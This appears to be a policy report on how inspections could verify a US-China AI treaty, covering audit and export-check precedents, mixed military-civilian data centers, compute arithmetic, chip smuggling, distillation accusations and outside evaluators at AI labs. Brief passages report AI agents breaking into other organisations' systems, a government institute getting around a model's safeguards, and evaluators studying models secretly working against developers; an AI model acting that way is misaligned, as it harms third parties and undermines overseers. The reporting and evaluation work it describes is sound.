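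American officials still have doubts. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into whether the board really had "robust access". In *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, Roland (2026) described the worry as a suspicion that China was gaming the agreement.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he observed inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). So the access has lasted four years, through a trade war and a change of American president. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service worried that China would confine inspectors to Hong Kong to keep them at a distance, so the work in Shanghai is modestly better than it had feared.

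### Visits to check exported goods

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles chemical inspections, also enforces US export controls. When a US company sells something sensitive abroad, such as a precision machine tool, BIS may run an end-use check to confirm that the buyer is genuine and uses the tool as promised. Its officials visit the buyer's premises, find the tool, compare its serial number with the paperwork and ask what it is used for.

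American export officers in China are diplomats and have no power to enter a factory. Under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004, they send each request to China's commerce ministry, which contacts the company, arranges a date and sends its own officials along. A company that invited the Americans directly would take a risk, because China's Export Control Law of 2020 forbids companies to give foreigners information about export controls if disclosing it could endanger national security.

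If BIS can't check a company, it can add the company to the Unverified List. The company's American suppliers then face more paperwork and can't use licence exemptions. The Entity List is much worse, because suppliers then need licences that BIS often refuses.

In February 2022, after the pandemic had held up visits for two years, BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List. They included two subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a private drug manufacturer that used American parts in its bioreactors. WuXi's shares fell sharply. The company had strong reason to want an inspection, but had to wait for the two governments to arrange it. BIS removed one subsidiary from the list that October and the other in December, after completing its checks.

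On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for foreign governments to allow export checks. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would move to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would move to put the company on the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it set these deadlines.

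| Date | Chinese organisations added | Chinese organisations removed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 33 | 0 |
| October 2022 | 31 | 9 |
| December 2022 | 0 | 25 |
| August 2023 | 0 | 27 |

These figures count organisations rather than visits. The deadline is probably why the checks went ahead, although China's pandemic restrictions would have ended eventually without any threat from Washington. China abandoned most of those restrictions only on 7 December 2022, about a week before BIS announced that it was removing the 25 organisations, so most of the checks must have taken place while travel was still difficult.

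The same policy didn't work on Russia. In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Moscow was still preventing checks. The United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow had little left to protect by cooperating.

Passing a check doesn't guarantee a company's supplies, either. BIS put Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker among the 31, on the Entity List that December because the company might supply Huawei, not because of a missed visit.

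### AI chips

End-use checks have been of little use for AI chips in China. From October 2022, American rules barred sales of the most advanced chips, so there were few licensed buyers to visit, and smuggled chips have no declared location for officials to check. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case, with conditions that included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before shipment. There is little public evidence that American officials have ever counted AI chips inside a Chinese data center, and a count would confirm only that the licensed chips were at their declared location.

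Beijing has also objected to proposed remote checks on chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed making advanced chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

### Whether the same pressure would open an AI developer

In both cases, companies that wanted American investors or parts could not admit inspectors until Beijing agreed, which it did when refusing would have hurt companies it valued. The two sides had discussed audits for years without result before the delisting law, although the CSRC credited the eventual agreement to mutual respect and professionalism. The Congressional Research Service thought the law had probably prompted China to negotiate, and the PCAOB (2022) gave the law full credit.

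The audit agreement is a poor guide to AI inspection, because audit papers mostly cover last year's sales and debts and are far less sensitive than training records. Beijing has accepted the loss of American investors when it considered information sensitive enough. Before it signed the agreement, it withdrew several of its largest state-owned companies from New York. Chinese regulators also opened a security investigation into Didi, a private ride-hailing company with detailed data on Chinese passengers and roads, days after it listed in New York in 2021. Didi left the exchange the following year.

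That objection is convincing for training records but much less so for chip counts. Matching serial numbers in a data center would be close to what the commerce ministry already arranges for machine tools. If a treaty began with chip counts, Beijing would have to accept a kind of check it has allowed before, although on a larger scale and at more sensitive sites.

Washington would also need leverage. It can't gain access to a data center by withholding chips it already refuses to sell, and DeepSeek has no American listing to lose. The threat of delisting would still worry Alibaba and Baidu, but Beijing might decide, as it did with Didi, that they could manage without a New York listing.

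These cases don't show how American companies would treat Chinese inspectors, because neither arrangement sent Chinese inspectors to American companies. The CSRC called the audit cooperation reciprocal, but hardly any American companies list on mainland exchanges. The nearest comparison is China's April 2025 restriction on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Western manufacturers complained that the Chinese commerce ministry wanted details of their production and customers before it would approve a sale. They had to choose between handing over the information and going without the magnets. WuXi would have faced much the same choice if Beijing had left the decision to the company.

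## Data centers that serve both civilian and military users

A government that let foreign inspectors count its chips would still want to keep them out of rooms its armed forces use. It could leave military bases off the list of sites to inspect, but an army unit might rent machines in the same commercial data center as a bank or a ministry. American officials suspect that China has many such shared sites, because its government encourages civilian companies to help the military. The Pentagon also buys computing and AI from American companies, but it publishes more about these purchases than China does.

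### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, facilities and suppliers between civilian industry and the military. An earlier policy, from 1978, encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian products (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). Hu Jintao, then China's president, introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi has made it central to his defence plans. One of its aims is to let more civilian firms compete for military contracts. Chinese officials now use the term less in public, but their goals appear unchanged.

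The Pentagon says China's military-civil fusion policy gives the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). But a national policy doesn't prove that any particular company works for the military, and contracts are better evidence of that.

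McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned companies' contracts were worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the others. iFlytek Digital was the only company without reported state ownership to win 20 or more. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek therefore each won fewer than 20, if they won any.

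Many of the contracts were for products such as robots and autonomous vehicles, which don't need a large data center. The notices that list a price total $535.5 million, about a third of what 50,000 advanced chips would cost at $30,000 each. So the PLA did not buy a leading AI cluster through these contracts. It could have bought one through classified contracts, which the study couldn't include.

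The PLA has also tried to buy its own chips. The data firm WireScreen found about 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware among 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that the military worked through research institutions and commercial firms. These attempts don't show that any chips arrived, but they suggest that some military AI work takes place on the military's own machines, where inspectors of commercial data centers wouldn't see it.

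### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, the Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The June 2026 version has 188 entries, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026). The Pentagon can't give contracts to listed companies, and from 2027 it faces restrictions on buying their products through third parties.

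The table lists the grounds for designation given in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The "state assets commission" holds the central government's shares in its companies.

| Company | On the June 2026 list | Published grounds |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom (including its cloud business), China Mobile | Yes | The state assets commission directly owns and controls them |
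| China Unicom | Yes | The state assets commission directly controls it |
| Huawei | Yes | Indirect ties to the state assets commission and direct ties to the industry ministry |
| Alibaba, Baidu | Yes, added in 2026 | Indirect ties to the state assets commission, and ties to the industry ministry |
| DeepSeek | No | None |

None of these entries mentions the PLA. The notice does mention it for some other companies, such as the shipping group COSCO, which it describes as officially acting on the PLA's behalf. The published grounds for the AI companies therefore show links to the Chinese state, which hardly anyone disputes, but don't establish whether the companies do military work.

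China's industry ministry also handles chemical weapons inspections in the country, so a firm's close work with it is weak evidence of military work. But the Pentagon's reasoning has some basis, because the ministry oversees seven universities that do weapons research.

Congress defined "Chinese military company" broadly, and courts generally defer to the Pentagon's decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Diplomacy may affect when the Pentagon publishes the 1260H list. The Pentagon released a version in February 2026, before Trump's May summit with Xi, and immediately withdrew it, though it said it was only reviewing the list for updates, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*.

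### The evidence on each company

Alibaba sued to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military affiliates, so the Pentagon had to show a court some of its evidence. It was mostly news reports, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). The strongest evidence is a satellite-positioning company that Alibaba set up with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. Alibaba gave up its half in 2018, though its executives allegedly still control a large stake. The Pentagon also cited data centers that Alibaba built with China Mobile. Inspectors might need both companies' cooperation to enter these buildings, though the partnership doesn't show that the PLA uses them.

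A more serious allegation came in November 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper couldn't verify the claim, and Alibaba called it completely false. Alibaba says its cloud serves businesses and consumers and that its directors have no military affiliation. In October 2026 it won an injunction, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for using the same lobbyists, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The court has yet to decide whether Alibaba belongs on the blacklist.

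The public evidence against Baidu is thinner. In January 2024, Baidu denied any partnership with military researchers who had tested a system on its Ernie chatbot, and said they could have used the public version. It calls its inclusion on the Pentagon's list "entirely baseless", according to WKYU.

In 2019 Bloomberg found that Huawei employees had worked with PLA researchers on at least ten research projects over a decade. Huawei said it didn't know of employees publishing such research as individuals and doesn't design products for the military. Joint papers are better evidence of a link to the military than ties to a ministry are, but they don't show that the PLA uses Huawei's data centers.

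DeepSeek isn't on the list, but the procurement records about its models are the most specific. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a November report by two US House committees, which cites a July PLA notice specifying DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, where the model was to support "intelligent attack". In January the PLA had sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

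These notices don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba sold the military anything, because anyone can download the weights of their open models. One request, in May, was for models that would run on a military network with no internet connection. Private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, and DeepSeek may know nothing about some of them. Inspectors could search every DeepSeek data center without finding any of this work.

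Other allegations imply a closer relationship. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but gave no public proof. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China says that Nvidia gave technical support for a DeepSeek model that the PLA later used. The PLA could have used the model without ever dealing with DeepSeek. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology, citing risks to American data and possible security flaws, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*.

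### Inside a telecom company's data center

The three state-owned telecom operators are the most likely to have military and civilian customers in the same data center, although most of their tenants are unknown. They own land, power connections and much of China's fibre-optic network. They rent out whole servers, shares of a server by the hour, and floor space for customers' own machines.

The government is joining their data centers and others into a national computing network. In 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme that steers new data centers towards eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces where power is cheap. In a 2025 plan, the industry ministry aims to connect the country's public computing under common standards by 2028. A customer in Shanghai could then rent spare chips in Gansu without knowing which building they were in.

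Customers might choose the same site for different reasons. A ministry or state company might want a state-owned landlord for sensitive data, while a private developer might just need chips. A military unit might want the fibre connection, or somewhere to run its payroll. But there is little public evidence of a PLA unit renting AI chips from one of the operators, so the claim that military customers share these sites is only an inference.

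Chinese law bars state secrets from unapproved systems, so secret military work should run on separate servers, probably in a separate room. Unclassified military work could run on the same machines as a private developer's jobs, in which case an inspector would find both in the same log.

Not every large Chinese site will have this problem. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026). If DeepSeek is the only user, inspectors won't have to avoid exposing other users' secrets.

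### American companies and the Pentagon

In 2014 Amazon opened a separate group of data centers, known as a cloud region, for the top-secret work of American intelligence agencies. It later added one for work classified as secret, and Microsoft offers both kinds. These regions have no connection to the public internet. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion in total.

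The Pentagon also buys from the developers of leading models. In 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, though it had a dispute with Anthropic early in 2026 over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. Less sensitive Pentagon work can run in data centers that also serve ordinary customers, with software separating the two. An inspector who read the job logs at an American cloud company might therefore find military jobs too.

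The public evidence that Google and OpenAI work for the Pentagon is stronger than the evidence that Alibaba or Baidu works for the PLA. That may only be because the United States publishes more about its contracts than China does.

The American sites that inspectors couldn't enter might also be very large. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on new computing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and less sensitive government regions. That would power about 900,000 AI chips if all of it went to them and each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Beijing would be unlikely to ignore that many chips just because they were used for government work.

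### Three ways to inspect a mixed site

The easiest way to protect military work at a shared site is to exclude the whole site from inspection. US law already allows this for security reasons, and China would presumably want the same right. Inspectors could then learn almost nothing about what the site was doing, though satellites and power records might show roughly how much computing it could do. A government could also keep inspectors out of a large commercial site by moving one small military office into it. Full exclusion therefore makes sense only for sites that do nothing but military work.

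A second option is to partition the site. The military customer gets a separate hall with its own servers, and inspectors see everything else. They can reconcile the chip-hours in the open part and conclude that no forbidden run took place there. They can also reduce their uncertainty about the closed hall. For example, they could count its chips before the military moves in, then check its door seals and power meter at each visit. A hall with 5,000 chips might draw about 7 megawatts, so inspectors would need an explanation for a reading of 14 megawatts.

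Inspectors would also have to check the data cables between the civilian and military halls. Otherwise, a developer could use chips in both halls for the same training run, and the open half of the log would understate the run's size. Partitioning the data center would also cost the cloud company money, because it couldn't rent idle chips in the military hall to anyone else.

Under managed access, inspectors could cover the whole site, but staff would replace customers' names in the job log with numbers. Inspectors might read that customer 17 used 4,000 chips for 60 days without learning whether it was a bank or an air force. If the log is accurate, they could tell whether any job exceeded the treaty's limit, and ask for more detail about only that job.

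The weakness is that inspectors depend more on the operator's records and on escorts who understand what they are showing. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge the commands the engineers gave them. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report. Governments that remember this case may send escorts who block anything they don't understand.

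Managed access would therefore work best for unclassified government jobs that share machines with civilian ones, and a partition would work best for secret work.

### What 5,000 closed chips could do

Suppose a site has 50,000 chips and the government closes 10 per cent of them to inspectors. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The 5,000 closed chips together perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

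The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The table shows how long closed chips would take to perform as many operations as each training run.

| Chips closed to inspectors | Operations in 90 days | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
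| 500 (1 per cent) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3 years | 79 years |
| 5,000 (10 per cent) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 116 days | 8 years |
| 25,000 (50 per cent) | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 23 days | 19 months |

Inspectors could therefore see 90 per cent of the site and still miss a training run the size of GPT-4's. That wouldn't matter much under a treaty that limited only the largest runs, since the chips in the closed part would need eight years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo made a similar point about the PLA's attempts to buy chips, saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement records show, according to Tom's Hardware.

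But the closed chips could achieve more than the number of operations suggests, because developers have learned to train better models with less computing. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, was more capable than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek's published figures imply that V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 5,000 closed chips could perform in 19 days.

The military might also not need to train a model from scratch, since it could copy a finished one into the closed hall, adapt it and run it there. A treaty that limited only training might allow this, but if the treaty also limited how governments used their models, it would be very hard to verify with any part of the site closed to inspectors.

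The calculation shows only what the chips could do, and a closed hall may spend most of its time on logistics or weather forecasts. Still, it suggests that a treaty should limit the number of closed chips rather than their share of a site. If DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia data center closed 10 per cent of its 160,000 chips, and those chips were as fast as the ones in the example, in 90 days they could perform two and a half times as many operations as GPT-4's training took. A limit for each site wouldn't be enough either, because a government could close 5,000 chips at each of ten sites. Training one model across all ten would be slower and harder than in a single building, but the treaty would need a national limit to rule it out.

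## What inspection would expose, and what firms already accept

Even at a data center with no military customers, a company would have reasons to keep inspectors out. Several Chinese developers would risk confirming American accusations that they used smuggled chips or copied American models. American developers would worry more about losing their training methods and models. But Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders examine some of their internal work. There is no public sign that a leading Chinese developer has done the same.

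### Smuggled and rented chips

US rules bar exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not say how the US government got this information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

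In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, of buying servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day.

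Technical evidence followed in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs published Will DePue's analysis, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. DePue recovered the traces from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older Nvidia generation. The method identifies the chips that created the starting values, but it doesn't prove that the same chips did the training or show which country they were in.

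Inspectors could find out both if they counted chips and read job logs. Washington could then add a company with smuggled chips to its Entity List. The threat is real but has been fairly weak so far. In November 2026, US officials had still not punished Chinese AI companies over the copying allegations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

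Rented chips would cause a different problem. US export rules have mainly covered shipping chips, so Chinese firms may be able to legally rent time abroad on chips they can't import. Suppose a Chinese developer's records show that a model took 3 million chip-hours to train, but the logs at its declared data centers in China account for only 1.2 million. The company would have to explain the other 1.8 million. If it named a cloud provider in Thailand, Washington might block chip sales to that provider. If it refused to explain, inspectors couldn't rule out a secret data center in China.

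### Copying American models

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading American companies forbid customers to distill the companies' models.

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the accusation.

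Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government probably knew. None of the six firms immediately responded to Bloomberg, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

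China's commerce ministry responded that the allegations were groundless and that distillation was common practice, including among American companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July it had claimed that some American companies had distilled Chinese models (Curierul Național, *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*). DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in 2025, during the peer review of a paper in Nature. It said its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its training data came from the web and so would have included some AI-written text.

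The American case is uneven. Anthropic can see its own accounts and traffic, so its figures deserve some weight. The agencies were less careful with dates. They said DeepSeek had drawn on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Researchers also questioned the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by copying Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported their complaint that there was no evidence for it, and Hamit noted how little time had passed between the two launches.

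Inspectors who read the training data could settle much of this, because a distilled data set would contain the American models' answers. Inspection would help a company that had done nothing wrong, but it would give the US government its best evidence for sanctions against a company that had.

### How well Chinese chips work

Job logs would also show how Huawei's AI chips perform in practice, which outsiders mostly have to guess. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had run into persistent problems training a model on Huawei chips and had used Nvidia's instead.

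Suppose a log shows that 10,000 Huawei chips took 60 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Each chip then averaged about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half of what an Nvidia H100 might achieve in similar work. The log would also show how often the run crashed. Inspectors could learn all this from one of Huawei's customers, so Huawei could not keep it secret by securing its own offices.

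Poor results would hurt Huawei's sales and suggest to Washington that its export controls were working. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips already showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese ones. Good results might persuade Washington to tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment. Beijing would therefore have its own reason to keep the logs private, even if DeepSeek didn't mind showing them.

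### What American developers would want to protect

An American developer's most valuable possession is the weights of its best model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without paying for the training and remove its safeguards. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less to fear from theft, because they publish the weights of their leading models. Alibaba publishes many of its models but withholds some of the strongest.

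Training data is sensitive for legal as well as commercial reasons. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* finds that OpenAI does not make clear exactly how it acquires data, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* finds similar gaps at Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. A full list of training files could help other authors sue.

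Customers' data is easier to protect. In a research pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers never received raw transcripts, and Anthropic left out business customers' conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Inspectors checking the size of a training run would need even less customer data.

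Companies might be more reluctant to reveal safety incidents, which can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already disclosed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. METR and another research group documented OpenAI's incident, and METR began investigating Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An inspection would do the most damage to a company that had kept an incident quiet.

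### Whether the leader or the follower loses more

If inspectors leaked training methods, the leading developer would usually lose more than its rivals. They would learn to do things they can't yet do, while it would learn little from their methods. The loss would be temporary, since rivals often find similar methods by themselves within months or years.

Methods that save computing power are an exception. Suppose a follower with 200,000 chips discovers how to train equally good models with half the computing power. The follower gains the equivalent of another 200,000 chips, but if the method leaks to a leader with a million chips, the leader gains the equivalent of another million. Developers short of chips have the most reason to look for such methods. DeepSeek has found several but published them itself, so an inspector could have taken little from it.

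A leak of methods would therefore hurt American companies more, while Chinese companies have more to lose from questions about where their chips and data came from. This makes chip counts harder to agree on than they look. Beijing already lets American officials check serial numbers on some exported goods, and a chip count would reveal little about OpenAI. But for a Chinese developer with smuggled Blackwell chips, the count could be the most dangerous part of the inspection.

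### What Chinese developers already accept

Under rules from 2023, Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data, and the company must then explain the data's source, size and type. A 2024 technical standard has companies check at least 4,000 randomly chosen samples by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Companies also test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions.

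The US federal government has no comparable review. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to get approval before releasing a model.

A Chinese developer might have its training-data files in better order than an American one when treaty inspectors arrived. But Chinese regulators look mainly for forbidden content, such as political criticism, and don't check how many chips a company used.

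In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and set up teams responsible for safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the text very similar to the commitments that 16 companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul companies also promised to define risks they would not accept and to say what they would do if a model posed those risks. The Chinese text says more about data security and open models.

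Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul. Singer reports that the organisers had approached others, and thinks their absence didn't necessarily mean they were uninterested. The industry ministry backed the Chinese version, which made it safer to sign. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, signed both, but the Biden administration still put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and it is one of the six companies accused in the September 2026 advisory. Neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese one lets foreign inspectors into a company's buildings.

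### Outsiders inside American laboratories

American developers have let governments test their models for several years. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, so it has already accepted evaluators from a foreign government, though an allied one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR and other private testers had also worked on its models.

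The access has limits. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

In September 2026, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI labs and pledged to give Anthropic's evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. In October it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and the internal tools that its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legal advice and the design of the models. Anthropic can demand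 redactions in narrow categories but can't block METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

This arrangement grew out of earlier work in which METR used unpublished evidence to review one of Anthropic's risk reports, as described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also sorts what companies tell it into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays it directly and already had a joint business with it.

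OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI offers evaluators unreleased models, source code and training data where their work requires it. But METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce has only six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

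Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the work but argued that it fell well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

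METR's work at Anthropic is good evidence that a developer can open many of its records without revealing its model designs. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a treaty inspector, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, so it would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese official inspecting its offices.

Outsiders have tested Chinese models, mostly without needing the developers' help. In 2025 the US government's institute evaluated several DeepSeek models by downloading the published weights. Tests like these show what a model can do, not how or where DeepSeek trained it. Nature's peer reviewers went a little further because they could question DeepSeek about its methods, but they relied on what the company chose to tell them.

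### European rules for both

The European Union's AI Act applies to both American and Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers don't include visits to data centers.

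Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies. Signing commits firms to less than it seems to, because the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining "appropriate", as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

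In late August 2026, the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set concerned safety and security. The other went to the 30 or more companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Commission.

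Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot compare the American answers with the Chinese ones. Receiving a request isn't a sign of wrongdoing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had not received one because they were already in close contact with her officials, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

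American companies have not always been forthcoming in Europe. Before the new powers took effect, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. It did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

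| Company | Pledges | Legal duties | Access for outsiders so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chinese safety commitments | Chinese review of public services; EU rules for models offered there | No known evaluator inside the company |
| Zhipu | Chinese and Seoul commitments | Same as DeepSeek | No known evaluator inside the company |
| Anthropic | Seoul commitments; EU code; embedded evaluators | California's reporting law; EU rules | Six METR staff since October 2026 |
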